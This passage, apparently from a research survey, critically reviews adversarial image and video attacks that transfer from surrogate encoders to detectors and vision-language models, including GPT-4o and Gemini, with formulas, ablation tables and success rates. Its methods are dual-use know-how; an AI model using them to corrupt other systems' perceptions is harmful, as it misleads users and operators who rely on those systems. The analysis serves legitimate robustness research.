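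To separate the two effects of temperature, researchers could rescale the contrastive gradient to a fixed length before adding it to the others. Temperature would then affect only which negatives matter most. They would also need to choose the temperature without testing on the victim models. Lu and colleagues compared temperatures by their effect on the victim detectors, which their assumed attacker cannot query. This is less of a concern for action detection, where a wide range of temperatures worked well, but for their other tasks they lowered the temperature to 0.005, a value outside the sweep.

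### Other explanations for the gain

The benefit may come from the negatives, which pull each frame towards the embeddings of other real frames. This may be especially harmful in action detection, because a detector has to find when an action starts and ends, and a frame that resembles one from another part of the video can blur those boundaries. If this explanation is right, a one-way loss with enough negatives should give most of the benefit. Varying the number of negatives while keeping the loss the same would test this.

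A better first step could also explain part of the gain. The first step of an L1 attack mostly amplifies the displacement from its starting noise, whereas the contrastive loss can provide a useful direction immediately.

A wasted first step matters more when the attack has only four steps. Suppose each step is 2/255, and a pixel's gradient has a random sign in the first step but the right sign in the last three. The pixel then finishes either 8/255 or 4/255 from its starting value, an average of 6/255. With a useful first step, it always reaches 8/255. An attack with twenty steps of 1/255 can still reach the limit after a wasted first step.

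The effect of momentum fits the explanation that the contrastive term helps by providing a useful first step. Adding momentum lowered AdaTAD's mAP by 1.9 points when the attack used only L1, but by 7.6 points when it also used the contrastive term. MI-FGSM carries the first gradient into every later step, so it benefits more from a good start. However, the same pattern could arise if contrastive gradients vary more between steps and momentum smooths them. A useful first step also can't be the whole explanation, because TVA clearly outperformed MI-FGSM on the multimodal model VideoLLaVA, where both used twenty steps. Giving the L1 and contrastive attacks the same first step would show how much of the difference remains.

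The extra term may also simply make the attack stronger on the surrogate. Lu and colleagues did not test this by stopping each attack once it had moved VideoMAE's embeddings by the same amount, then comparing the damage to AdaTAD. A contrastive loss that reduced overfitting would do more damage to AdaTAD for the same shift in VideoMAE's embeddings.

These experiments therefore support using a contrastive term to attack detectors on THUMOS14, but they do not show that correcting gradient asymmetry reduces overfitting. Showing that would require the two-way loss to outperform each one-way loss with the same weights, negatives and effect on the surrogate.

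The gain also depends on the data and the victim model. On Charades, full TVA with momentum lowered the mean mAP only from 6.04 to 3.89, compared with 9.93 to 1.23 on THUMOS14. AdaTAD's score fell from 10.06 to 6.25. Both attacks used the same number of steps and loss weights as on THUMOS14, so a useful first step or a well-chosen temperature does not guarantee a large improvement. On the multimodal model LLaVA-NeXT, TVA raised the average success rate over MI-FGSM by only one to two points.

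### Removing the negatives in VCP-Attack

Another attack provides a more direct test of what negatives contribute. *VCP-Attack* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, CVPR 2026) alters images to make a vision-language model describe a chosen target, such as a zebra in place of a cockatoo. It computes each perturbation on eight CLIP-style encoders, using a contrastive loss that pulls the image's embedding towards 50 reference images of the target and pushes it away from 50 of the original subject.

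The attack makes these comparisons in a ten-dimensional subspace, which it finds by principal component analysis (PCA), a method that identifies the directions along which a set of embeddings varies most. The researchers tested the images on seven open vision-language models with between 7 and 78 billion parameters. A separate language model judged whether each caption was closer to the target or to the original subject. An attack counted as successful only if the verdict stayed the same when the two options were swapped.

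| Version of VCP-Attack | Average success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Full attack, with the hardest negatives | 94.20 |
| Randomly chosen negatives | 93.67 |
| No negatives | 86.21 |
| Five reference images of each kind | 89.43 |
| Four surrogates | 87.64 |
| PCA subspace never updated | 92.73 |

Removing the negatives lowered the attack's success rate by 8.0 points, slightly more than removing half the surrogates did. This is good evidence that negatives can improve an attack on unfamiliar models. The drop was largest for the 78-billion-parameter version of InternVL3, where success fell from 94.4 to 82.9 per cent. Even without negatives, the attack beat the earlier M-Attack's 71.89 per cent by 14 points, so most of its advantage over M-Attack must come from its other components.

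Choosing the hardest negatives gained only half a point over choosing them at random. The average success rate stayed between 93.4 and 94.2 per cent as the researchers varied the contrastive temperature from 0.05 to 0.5, along with another setting of the loss. Both results are evidence against the idea that a contrastive attack generally needs a low temperature to focus on hard negatives.

The VCP-Attack results also fit the suggestion that temperature matters in TVA partly because it changes the contrastive term's weight. TVA adds its contrastive term to an L1 distance, whereas VCP-Attack compares embeddings only through a contrastive loss. The comparison is indirect because the attacks differ in other ways. All of VCP-Attack's candidate negatives show the original subject, so even a randomly chosen negative is close to the relevant concept. The VCP-Attack tests also did not reach temperatures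 as low as TVA's 0.01, and their success rate of nearly 94 per cent leaves little room for improvement.

### Pushing and pulling in a pairwise attack

Zhao and colleagues attack the ballot-mark system MarkMatch by pushing matching pairs apart and pulling mismatched pairs together, but they did not test the attack with either aim removed. Their only ablation of the attack concerned the perturbation budget. When they lifted the L2 limit but kept a per-pixel limit of 16/255, MarkMatch's accuracy fell from 38.6 to 37.8 per cent, so the per-pixel limit was already the main constraint on the perturbation.

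Their other measurements give some idea of how much each aim contributed. MarkMatch scores a pair by dividing its cosine similarity by a temperature of 0.07. The attack lowered this score by an average of 12.47 for matching pairs and raised it by 2.70 for mismatched ones. Pushing matching pairs apart therefore accounted for 82 per cent of the change in the gap between matching and mismatched scores.

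Making mismatched pairs more similar still affected MarkMatch's decisions. Matching and mismatched pairs were about equally common in the data, so rejecting every matching pair would alone reduce accuracy to about 50 per cent. MarkMatch's accuracy of 38.6 per cent means it must also have accepted more than a fifth of the mismatched pairs. On two signature-verification systems, accuracy fell only to 50.0 and 50.1 per cent. If those test sets were also balanced, a system that gave every pair the same answer would score about the same, and only one of the two aims would have been needed.

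Zhao and colleagues did not test their perturbation generator on an unseen victim model, and their transfer baseline used a different attack. Their results therefore do not show whether pushing and pulling embeddings reduces overfitting to the surrogate.

### Generator attacks from 2024

Two older attacks show why the label "contrastive" can be misleading in an ablation. Both train a perturbation generator and build on BIA, which trains its generator to lower the cosine similarity between clean and adversarial features at a middle layer of VGG-16.

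*FACL-Attack* (Yang, Jeong and Yoon, 2024) divides each image into frequency bands. Low frequencies carry broad changes in brightness and colour, while high frequencies carry fine texture. The added loss pushes the clean and adversarial features of the middle band apart and keeps those of the other bands together. The reasoning is that middle frequencies contain shapes that remain useful across datasets. Unlike InfoNCE, this loss has no negatives from other images. A second component randomises the low and high frequencies of the training images.

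The researchers tested the generator on classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft, and separately on seven ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the accuracy after the attack, with the standard deviation over three seeds.

| Components | Birds, cars and aircraft (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BIA's cosine loss | 49.73 ± 1.18 | 24.20 ± 0.71 |
| With randomisation | 46.24 ± 0.21 | 20.28 ± 1.25 |
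| With the frequency-band loss | 45.36 ± 0.38 | 20.70 ± 0.61 |
| With both | 44.05 ± 1.25 | 19.66 ± 0.67 |

On its own, the frequency-band loss strengthened the attack by 4.4 points on the unfamiliar datasets and 3.5 on ImageNet. When the generator also used randomisation, the gains fell to 2.2 and 0.6 points, and the ImageNet gain was smaller than the variation between seeds. The two components seem to provide much the same benefit, at least on ImageNet.

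FACL-Attack comes closer than TVA to comparing attacks that are equally strong on the surrogate. BIA reduced the accuracy of the surrogate, VGG-16, to 1.55 per cent, and the full FACL-Attack reduced it to 1.45 per cent. On the six other ImageNet classifiers, mean accuracy was 28.7 per cent under BIA and 22.7 per cent under FACL-Attack. This improvement is therefore unlikely to come from a stronger effect on the surrogate's predictions, although the two attacks could still have changed its features by different amounts. The full attack also includes randomisation, so the improvement can't be credited to the frequency-band loss alone.

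Simple alternatives sometimes worked as well. With an optional module that randomly normalises the training images, BIA reduced accuracy to 43.17 per cent on the unfamiliar datasets and 17.87 per cent on the ImageNet classifiers, compared with 44.05 and 19.66 per cent for FACL-Attack. Adding the module to FACL-Attack weakened the attack on the unfamiliar datasets, where accuracy rose to 50.06 per cent. The researchers suspect that the two forms of randomisation conflict.

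*Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Jeong and Yoon, 2024) describes the same team's other attack, which added CLIP as a second model. Its contrastive loss, PDCL, pulls the adversarial image's CLIP embedding towards the text embedding of an unrelated class. It also pushes the image embedding away from the text embedding of the true class until the distance reaches a set margin. The attacker therefore needs labels to train the generator, but not to use it.

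| Loss added to BIA | Birds, cars and aircraft (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.07 | 42.93 |
| Loss from GAMA, an earlier CLIP-based attack | 48.56 | 40.91 |
| PDCL with a handwritten text prompt | 46.69 | 40.35 |
| PDCL with a learned text prompt | 43.91 | 38.60 |

These ImageNet scores are higher than those in the FACL-Attack table because the victim models exclude VGG-16 and include two vision transformers. PDCL changes BIA's loss, but it also adds a second surrogate and class labels, so comparing the two does not show how much the contrastive loss contributes. A suitable control would add a plain distance loss on CLIP's image embeddings.

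GAMA's loss also uses CLIP, which makes it a closer comparison. With a handwritten prompt, PDCL improved on it by 1.9 points on the unfamiliar datasets but only 0.6 on ImageNet. Three runs of the learned-prompt version had a standard deviation of 0.60 on ImageNet, so the smaller gain may be due to chance. Those runs averaged 39.39 per cent, and the 38.60 in the table was the best of the three.

Even the full attack had little effect on the vision transformers. ViT-B/16 classified 65.5 per cent of images correctly, compared with 67.1 per cent under BIA, and ViT-L/16 classified 72.5 per cent, against 73.2 per cent. CLIP's image encoder in this attack was also a ViT-B/16, so neither a contrastive loss nor a surrogate with the victim's architecture was enough for strong transfer.

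## Experiments that try to reduce surrogate overfitting

The direct test of a remedy for surrogate overfitting is to compare attacks that do equal damage to the surrogate, with and without the remedy. Few studies set out to run this test, but some report enough results to approximate it. The remedies change the gradient, the part of the loss surface where the attack ends up, or the surrogates.

### Subtracting part of the gradient

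Yu and colleagues found that perturbations made from noise or an average image still fool the surrogate. Their method, DeBias-Attack, uses such a perturbation to estimate which part of the gradient reflects the surrogate's own tendencies, then subtracts some of that part.

The attack works on three perturbations at once. The main perturbation follows an ordinary attack that lowers the similarity between a photograph and its caption. The reference perturbation does the same for the average of all images in the dataset, with a little fresh noise at every step. An extra loss term keeps the reference from copying the main perturbation. The attack then adds each of the two to the photograph and computes their gradients, $g_m$ and $g_r$. The correction is

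$$c = \frac{\max(g_m\cdot g_r,\,0)}{\lVert g_r\rVert_2^2}, \qquad d = g_m - \beta c\,g_r,$$

where $\beta$ sets its strength. The third perturbation is the one the attacker uses. It moves each pixel by the sign of $g + d$, where $g$ is its own gradient.

Suppose an image has two pixels, $g$ and $g_m$ are both $(5, 1)$, and $g_r$ is $(1, 1)$. The victim's gradient, which the attacker can't see, is $(1, -1)$. Without the correction, the attack raises both pixels and the victim's loss stays the same. With $\beta = 0.9$, $d$ is $(2.3, -1.7)$ and $g + d$ is $(7.3, -0.7)$. The attack now raises the first pixel and lowers the second, so the victim's loss rises by twice the step size.

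Yu and colleagues prove that, to first order, the correction helps when the victim's gradient points partly against the reference gradient and has no effect when the two are perpendicular. They are perpendicular in the example, but the correction still helps because of the sign operation, which the proof leaves out. The correction can also do harm. If the victim's gradient were $(1, 1)$, the correction would cancel the whole effect of the step.

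Yu and colleagues varied $\beta$ with ALBEF as the surrogate. For each value, the next table gives the percentage of cases in which the attack stopped a model from retrieving the right caption.

| $\beta$ | ALBEF (surrogate) | TCL | CLIP (transformer) | CLIP (convolutional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 93.3 | 56.9 | 59.3 |
| 0.5 | 100.0 | 92.3 | 61.1 | 64.6 |
| 0.7 | 100.0 | 91.2 | 63.9 | 67.1 |
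| 0.9 | 100.0 | 91.9 | 70.1 | 70.9 |
| 1.0 | 100.0 | 89.5 | 63.9 | 66.9 |
| 1.5 | 100.0 | 88.7 | 61.6 | 64.5 |

This comes close to the direct test, because only $\beta$ changes and the surrogate fails every time. Success rose by 13.1 and 11.6 points on the two CLIP models but fell by 1.4 points on TCL, whose design resembles ALBEF's. We would expect this if the correction removed something that ALBEF and TCL share but CLIP lacks.

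Two attacks can both reach a 100 per cent success rate on the surrogate while moving its embeddings by different distances. But subtracting part of the surrogate's gradient should weaken the attack on the surrogate, if it has any effect on it, so an undetected gain in strength is an unlikely explanation.

The sharp peak at $\beta = 0.9$ is harder to explain. Yu and colleagues suggest that stronger corrections remove useful parts of the gradient. However, the attack never corrects $g$, so if $g$ resembles $g_m$, a $\beta$ of 1 removes only about half of the shared component from the sum, and there should be no abrupt change at that value. An attacker would have trouble finding the peak without testing on the victim models. With $\beta$ at 0.7 or 1.0, the correction keeps between half and two-thirds of its benefit.

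Yu and colleagues also varied the reference image. The success rate on the transformer CLIP was 70.1 per cent with the average image and light noise, 68.7 per cent with plain grey and light noise, and 65.9 per cent with the average image alone. Even the weakest version beat the uncorrected attack by 9 points, so the choice of image matters less than having a correction at all. An unrelated photograph would be a useful control, because if it worked equally well, the reference image's lack of content could not explain the gain.

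Yu and colleagues also compared how much the final and main perturbations reduced the similarity between image and caption on the victim models. The final perturbation reduced it further for 99.1 per cent of images on TCL, but for only 75.9 and 79.1 per cent on the CLIP models. TCL is the one victim on which the correction slightly reduced success, so the correction cannot explain all of this advantage. Some of it may come from combining two gradients at every step, as the final perturbation does.

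DeBias-Attack improved most on earlier attacks when the surrogate was a CLIP model. With the convolutional CLIP, it fooled ALBEF in 50.2 per cent of cases and TCL in 59.1 per cent, compared with 36.9 and 36.1 per cent for GLEAM, a strong earlier method. It did worse than GLEAM when transferring from TCL to ALBEF, at 93.4 against 98.2 per cent. These figures compare whole attacks, which also differ in the caption words they replace. Yu and colleagues report 97.7 per cent for transfer from ALBEF to TCL in this comparison, but 91.9 per cent in the $\beta$ test with the same settings. GLEAM's 96.3 per cent lies between the two, so it is unclear which attack was stronger on that pair.

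### Noise and a universal starting point

Xia and colleagues have a different problem, because their victims are fine-tuned copies of the surrogate, SAM. Their attack, UMI-GRAT, has two parts. One is the gradient robust loss, which uses random noise to imitate the changes that fine-tuning makes. If $d_i$ is the displacement of the features after block $i$ and the encoder has $m$ blocks, the attack maximises

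$$\Big\lVert d_m + \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\varepsilon_i\, d_i \Big\rVert,$$

where the $\varepsilon_i$ are Gaussian noise.

The other part is a universal starting perturbation, which Xia and colleagues trained on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and 10,000 of SAM's own training images. Each training update averages two objectives. The first is for the unchanged perturbation to displace the embeddings of most images, and the second is for it to become much stronger after five more attack steps on any one image. For a new image, the attacker adjusts this perturbation with a single step that brings the image's average features closer to those of natural photographs, then takes ten ordinary attack steps.

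Xia and colleagues tested each part separately, with a budget of 10/255 and MI-FGSM as the base attack. In the table, a stronger attack gives a lower Dice score and higher errors.

| Attack | CT scans, Dice score (%) | Shadows, error rate | Camouflage, mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.88 | 1.43 | 0.025 |
| MI-FGSM | 40.83 | 4.31 | 0.214 |
| With universal start | 37.54 | 4.72 | 0.247 |
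| With gradient robust loss | 6.34 | 8.07 | 0.218 |
| With both | 5.22 | 12.46 | 0.248 |

The gradient robust loss had a large effect on the CT-scan and shadow models, the two with a large embedding gap under MI-FGSM, and almost none on the camouflage model. A loss that made every attack stronger would probably have helped on the camouflage model too, so these results support the claim that the gradient robust loss reduces overfitting.

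The embedding distances support the same conclusion. On the CT-scan and shadow models, the gap between the surrogate's displacement and the victim's was much smaller with UMI-GRAT than with MI-FGSM. This measurement reflects the whole attack, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

Whether the loss works by imitating fine-tuning is less clear. A short calculation, which is not in Xia and colleagues' paper, suggests another explanation. If the noise is independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the average value of the squared L2 version is

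$$\lVert d_m\rVert_2^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{(m-1)^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\lVert d_i\rVert_2^2.$$

On average, the noise adds a reward for moving the features at every intermediate block, much as the older attack TAP does on classifiers. The L1 version tends to do the same, but its formula is less simple. Perturbations that disturb many layers may transfer better even if the noise doesn't resemble fine-tuning. Replacing the noise with a fixed reward of the same average size would separate this explanation from the one based on fine-tuning.

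In tests on the three sizes of SAM, MI-FGSM and UMI-GRAT did nearly equal damage to the base model when it was the surrogate, reducing its mean average precision to 1.24 and 0.65 per cent, which allows a fairly even comparison of how well they transfer. The attacks made on the base model reduced the large model to 14.17 per cent with MI-FGSM and 3.67 per cent with UMI-GRAT. UMI-GRAT also transferred better with the huge model as surrogate, reducing the large model to 10.00 per cent, compared with 15.58 for MI-FGSM. But with the large model as surrogate, UMI-GRAT transferred worse to both of the others, reducing the base model to 16.41 per cent, compared with 14.18 for MI-FGSM.

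The improvement therefore holds for some surrogates but not all. The strongest result may also be partly due to the universal perturbation, which came from the huge model and so acts as a second surrogate.

### Searching for flat regions

Other remedies leave the gradient alone and look for perturbations that keep working when the image changes slightly. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022) introduced this approach in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*. Their method, RAP, solves

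$$\min_{x'}\;\max_{\lVert n\rVert_\infty\le\rho}\; L(x'+n),$$

where $L$ is a loss that is low when the attack succeeds and $x'$ must stay within the perturbation budget. At each step, RAP first searches for the small change $n$ that does most to undo the attack. It then computes the gradient at $x'+n$ and uses it to update $x'$. If the loss is nearly linear within the neighbourhood, the inner maximum is $L(x') + \rho\lVert\nabla L(x')\rVert_1$, so RAP penalises steep slopes.

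With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, RAP raised the success rate of a momentum attack from 85.8 to 95.0 per cent on DenseNet-121 and from 50.3 to 75.9 per cent on Inception-v3. The effect depended heavily on the surrogate. When Qin and colleagues added RAP to I-FGSM with VGG-16 as the surrogate, the success rate changed by less than 3 percentage points on each of three victim models.

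The search slows the attack down at first, so Qin and colleagues also tried a late start, in which the first 100 of 400 steps omit it. They measured the effect on targeted attacks, which succeed only if the victim model predicts a particular wrong class. Their base attack combined momentum, smoothed gradients and random resizing. The table adds the number of gradients each version needs per image, calculated from the published settings.

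| Attack | Gradients | DenseNet-121 (%) | VGG-16 (%) | Inception-v3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base attack | 400 | 74.9 | 62.8 | 10.9 |
| Ten random resizings per step | 4,000 | 76.9 | 66.9 | 11.2 |
| RAP | 3,600 | 78.2 | 72.9 | 28.3 |
| RAP with late start | 2,800 | 88.5 | 81.5 | 33.2 |

Averaging over ten resized copies (second row) takes slightly more computation than RAP but barely improves on the base attack, so extra computation alone does not explain RAP's gain on Inception-v3.

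The experiments don't compare the attacks at equal strength on the surrogate. Qin and colleagues' transfer results cover only the victim models. They also measured how the surrogate's loss changes as the adversarial image moves in random directions, and RAP's images lay in flatter regions than those of the base attacks. But each curve plots the change from its own starting value, so the curves don't show which attack started with the lower loss. Flatness in random directions is also a weaker property than flatness in the worst direction, which RAP optimises.

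The size of the neighbourhood also raises doubt about the explanation. In most of the experiments, $\rho$ was 16/255, the same as the perturbation budget, so the neighbourhood always includes the clean image. No adversarial image can therefore be flat across it, and an exact inner search would always find a point at least as bad for the attacker as the clean image. Yet Qin and colleagues found that larger neighbourhoods generally gave better transfer, with good results at 12/255 and 16/255. RAP may help partly because it takes gradients at points where the attack is still failing, rather than refining an attack that already works on the surrogate.

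Later methods measure flatness differently. PGN, the attack from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, penalises the size of the gradient near the adversarial image. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, by Zhang and colleagues, combines RAP's measure with PGN's and also spreads out the nearby points that the attack samples. To link the loss to transfer, they showed that perturbations made on Inception-v3 fooled victims on more images when the attack loss on those victims was lower. This is almost true by definition, since a low attack loss on a victim means that the victim classifies badly. It is therefore little evidence that flatness on the surrogate is the cause.

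Nearly all of this evidence concerns label attacks on classifiers, but Xia and colleagues used PGN to displace SAM's embeddings. On CT scans, PGN was slightly weaker than MI-FGSM, leaving a Dice score of 43.15 per cent rather than 40.83. On shadows it was stronger, raising the error rate to 5.16 rather than 4.31, but the gradient robust loss raised it to 8.07. These results fit the theory that flatness does not make the surrogate's sensitivities more like the victim's. When Xia and colleagues added their gradient robust loss to PGN, the Dice score on CT scans fell to 15.51 per cent, so PGN alone had left most of the mismatch.

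### Using more varied surrogates

An attacker can also address the mismatch by changing the surrogates. Varying a single network at random takes little compute. The ghost network method, which Qin and colleagues tested alongside RAP, multiplies ResNet-50's skip connections (the shortcuts that carry features past a block of layers) by new random numbers at each step, so every step uses a different surrogate.

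Adding ghost networks to the targeted base attack raised success from 74.9 to 85.9 per cent on DenseNet-121, from 62.8 to 80.7 on VGG-16 and from 10.9 to 24.9 on Inception-v3. On VGG-16, ghost networks did almost as well as RAP with a late start, which needs seven times as many gradients. Combining the two methods raised success on Inception-v3 to 49.7 per cent, well above either alone, so they seem to correct at least partly different weaknesses.

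Zheng and colleagues combined RAP with varied surrogates, which they recommend based on their theory. They fine-tuned five networks for 40 epochs each at a high learning rate and saved the weights after every epoch, which gave them 200 surrogates. Their attack, DRAP, makes one update on each surrogate in turn.

DRAP also computes a separate reverse perturbation for each surrogate, whereas RAP would use one for the whole group. Suppose one surrogate's loss rises by 1 when a pixel goes up and falls by 1 when it goes down, and another's does the opposite. A shared reverse perturbation cannot raise their average loss, so the region looks flat. Separate perturbations raise both losses by 1 and reveal the slope. The average of the separate maxima is never lower than the maximum of the average, so DRAP's test of flatness is stricter.

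Zheng and colleagues compared untargeted attacks at the small budget of 4/255. The table gives their average success on normally trained convolutional networks. SIA applies different random transformations to different parts of the image and does not search for flat regions.

| Attack | Surrogates | Average success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 5 | 40.4 |
| RAP | 5 | 45.2 |
| MI-FGSM | 5 | 55.1 |
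| PGN | 5 | 66.1 |
| DRAP | 200 | 80.3 |
| SIA | 5 | 82.9 |

DRAP beats RAP by 35 points, but the two attacks differ in the number of surrogates, the use of momentum and the kind of reverse perturbation, so the comparison doesn't show how much flatness contributed. Giving MI-FGSM the same 200 surrogates, one per step, would be a simple control. RAP did worse than plain momentum here, so its gains at 16/255 may not carry over to smaller budgets. SIA's result shows that varying the image can work as well on these victims as collecting 200 sets of weights.

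These experiments don't compare the attacks at equal strength on the surrogate, and it is not obvious how to do so when the group of surrogates keeps changing. One option is to set aside some saved weights that the attack never uses. If success rises on both these and the attacked weights, but not on other architectures, the attack has overfitted the architecture rather than the particular weights.

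The surrogates can also differ in training method, as in DSVA, the generator attack on DINO and MAE. DINO learned to produce similar features for different views of an image, and MAE learned to fill in missing patches. A perturbation that disrupts both is less likely to depend on details specific to either training method. However, DSVA's benchmark score covers the complete attack, so it does not separate the benefit of a second encoder from that of training a generator on many images.

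### What the remedies cost

Studies often give a new attack more computing time than the attack it is meant to improve. The estimates below come from published settings and measured times.

| Remedy | Cost per image | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost networks | About the same as the base attack | None |
| UMI-GRAT | 1.1 times MI-FGSM | Universal perturbation from 20,000 images |
| DeBias-Attack | About 5 gradients per step, against 1 for PGD | Average image and an analysis of caption embeddings |
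| RAP with late start | 7 times the base attack | None |
| PGN | 12 times MI-FGSM | None |
| DRAP | About a tenth of RAP on five surrogates | Fine-tuning five networks for 40 epochs each |

DRAP needs less compute per image than RAP because it makes 200 updates, each on one network, while RAP makes 400, each on all five. This comparison assumes that both take the same number of inner steps, and it ignores the late start. Because DRAP also requires fine-tuning, it is worthwhile only for an attacker with many images to alter.

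Qin and colleagues argue that an attack's success matters more than its running time, because the attacker does the work before contacting the victim. This is reasonable for an attacker with a few images, but a comparison between attacks is still unfair if one uses more computation. In its eight steps, DeBias-Attack computes enough gradients for about forty steps of PGD or for several attempts from different starting points. This objection applies less to Yu and colleagues' test of $\beta$ than to their comparison with other attacks, because every row with a nonzero $\beta$ uses the same amount of computation, and success still varied by up to 9 points on the transformer CLIP.

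UMI-GRAT's preparation takes a lot of computation. Seven passes over 20,000 images, with five attack steps per image in each pass for just one of the two aims, require 700,000 gradients, the same number as 70,000 complete ten-step attacks. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the victim model. On CT scans, the gradient robust loss achieved nearly all of the effect without the universal start. On shadows, leaving out the universal start reduced the error rate from 12.46 to 8.07, and on camouflaged objects almost all of the improvement came from the universal start.

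## Attacks on fine-tuned, multimodal and commercial models

An attack that disrupts an action detector, a video chatbot or a commercial assistant is a practical threat, however it works. Whether it also provides evidence about surrogate overfitting depends on how much the system's encoder differs from the surrogate.

### Systems that contain the surrogate

On THUMOS14, Lu and colleagues nearly eliminated the performance of the three action detectors that use frozen VideoMAE features. On Charades, TVA with momentum lowered these detectors' mAP from about 30 per cent to between 2.8 and 3.6 per cent. Plain I-FGSM lowered it almost as much, to between 4.0 and 4.6 per cent, so an attacker who has the detector's own encoder doesn't need a special loss.

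Lu and colleagues also attacked three multimodal models that pass video features to a language model and answer multiple-choice questions. They computed each perturbation on an open encoder that the attacked model uses with frozen weights. The table gives the published average success rates (%), counting an attack as successful if it turns a correct answer into a wrong one. MVBench covers 20 kinds of question about video, and the SEEDBench tests covered three.

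| Victim and benchmark | Surrogate | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | TVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaVA, MVBench | LanguageBind | 29.5 | 25.8 | 42.1 |
| VideoLLaVA, SEEDBench | LanguageBind | 33.3 | 3.8 | 53.9 |
| VideoChat2, SEEDBench | Q-Former | 45.3 | 47.0 | 48.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, MVBench | SigLIP | 33.7 | 51.5 | 52.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, SEEDBench | SigLIP | 36.9 | 59.1 | 61.4 |

The attacker never sees the questions, so these results show that damage to an encoder spreads to many tasks. They don't show transfer between independent encoders, because the surrogate is part of the victim. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the harm passes mainly through the visual features even when an attack optimises through both the encoder and the language model, which helps explain why attacking the encoder is enough.

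The damage varied widely between tasks. On VideoLLaVA, TVA turned 79.0 per cent of correct answers wrong for fine-grained actions and 68.0 per cent for interactions with objects, but only 18.0 per cent for the direction of movement. For object existence, the figure was 13.2 per cent, slightly below I-FGSM's 14.2 per cent.

TVA's large advantage on VideoLLaVA depends on baselines that look unreliable. TVA uses MI-FGSM as its optimiser, so MI-FGSM is the natural comparison. On SEEDBench, adding momentum to I-FGSM, which gives MI-FGSM, reduced its success rate from 33.3 to 3.8 per cent on VideoLLaVA but raised it from 36.9 to 59.1 per cent on LLaVA-NeXT. On MVBench, 17 of the 20 MI-FGSM scores for VideoLLaVA are whole or half percentages, as they would be if each task had 200 questions. The other attacks' scores fit smaller question totals that vary by task, so the MI-FGSM scores may use a different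 definition of success. The simple means of the MVBench task scores, 41.0 per cent for TVA and 26.9 per cent for I-FGSM, also differ from the published averages.

The LLaVA-NeXT scores have neither problem, but TVA's lead over MI-FGSM on this model is small. More than a third of its lead on MVBench came from one of the 19 tasks that Lu and colleagues list for the model.

### Fine-tuned encoders

AdaTAD, the detector that fine-tunes VideoMAE, lost most of its performance too. Its mAP on THUMOS14 fell from 53.17 per cent to between 3.05 and 10.68 per cent, and Lu and colleagues got the lowest score by combining TVA with FTM. On Charades, its mAP fell from 36.05 per cent to between 5.71 and 8.18 per cent, while FTM alone reduced it to 8.82 per cent.

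Fine-tuning gave AdaTAD little protection, but this may not hold for other fine-tuned systems. AdaTAD's design uses parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains relatively few weights and may leave the encoder close to the public version. Pulfer and colleagues' attack on DINOv2 still worked well after fine-tuning with LoRA, another parameter-efficient method, but had little effect after full fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues did not test a detector with a fully fine-tuned encoder.

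### Systems with a different open encoder

The Grounding-Driven Attack (GDA), which Zhang and colleagues first released in February 2026, targets systems whose encoders differ from the surrogate. It asks GPT-4o for a short caption of the image, finds the regions that match the caption and gives them more of the perturbation budget. It then increases three cosine distances:

- between the altered image and the caption
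- between all the tokens of the altered image and those of the clean image
- between the patches that show each object named in the caption and the average clean embedding of those patches.

Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations on CLIP ViT-L/14 at an average budget of 8/255 and asked each victim model to describe the altered image. An attack counted as successful if a vision-language model, shown the clean image, judged that the description could not reasonably apply to it.

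| Victim | Image encoder | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 55.4 |
| InternVL3 | InternViT | 41.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Its own vision transformer | 39.0 |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 38.6 |
| Kimi-VL | MoonViT | 33.2 |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 16.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Undisclosed | 12.4 |

The attack worked best on OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, which both contain the surrogate, and worst on the commercial models. On LLaVA, the success rate fell from 55.4 to 19.6 per cent when DINOv2 replaced the matching surrogate. But the attack was almost twice as successful on OpenFlamingo as on LLaVA, even though they share an encoder, so the rest of the system also has a large effect.

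An ablation on LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 suggests that the uneven budget added 5.8 to 7.8 points, though some of this gain may come from the higher limit on the favoured pixels.

### Disrupting commercial models

Lu and colleagues tried TVA on two commercial models, using SigLIP as the surrogate and doubling the budget to 16/255. On SEEDBench's action-recognition questions, the attack flipped 48.8 per cent of Gemini 2.0 Flash's correct answers to wrong ones, and 33.3 per cent of GPT-5 mini's. They report no other attack for comparison, so it isn't clear whether TVA's losses were responsible. The sample was also small, at 100 videos for each SEEDBench task. Even if Gemini had answered all 100 questions correctly before the attack, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its result would run from about 39 to 59 per cent.

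Zhang and colleagues strengthened GDA against commercial models by using three CLIP encoders as surrogates and randomly resizing and padding the image during the attack. Success rose from 16.6 to 80.0 per cent on GPT-4o and from 12.4 to 66.8 per cent on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and reached 81.7 per cent on the newer GPT-5.4. With a single surrogate, doubling the budget to 16/255 raised success on GPT-4o and Gemini to no more than about 20 per cent. These results are consistent with the single-encoder attack overfitting its surrogate, although the test doesn't separate the effects of the extra surrogates and the random resizing.

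With the same additions, VT-Attack, an older encoder attack, succeeded on 64.3 per cent of images against GPT-4o, 58.5 per cent against Gemini and 63.7 per cent against GPT-5.4. GDA's new objective and uneven budget therefore account for 8 to 18 percentage points of its success on these models.

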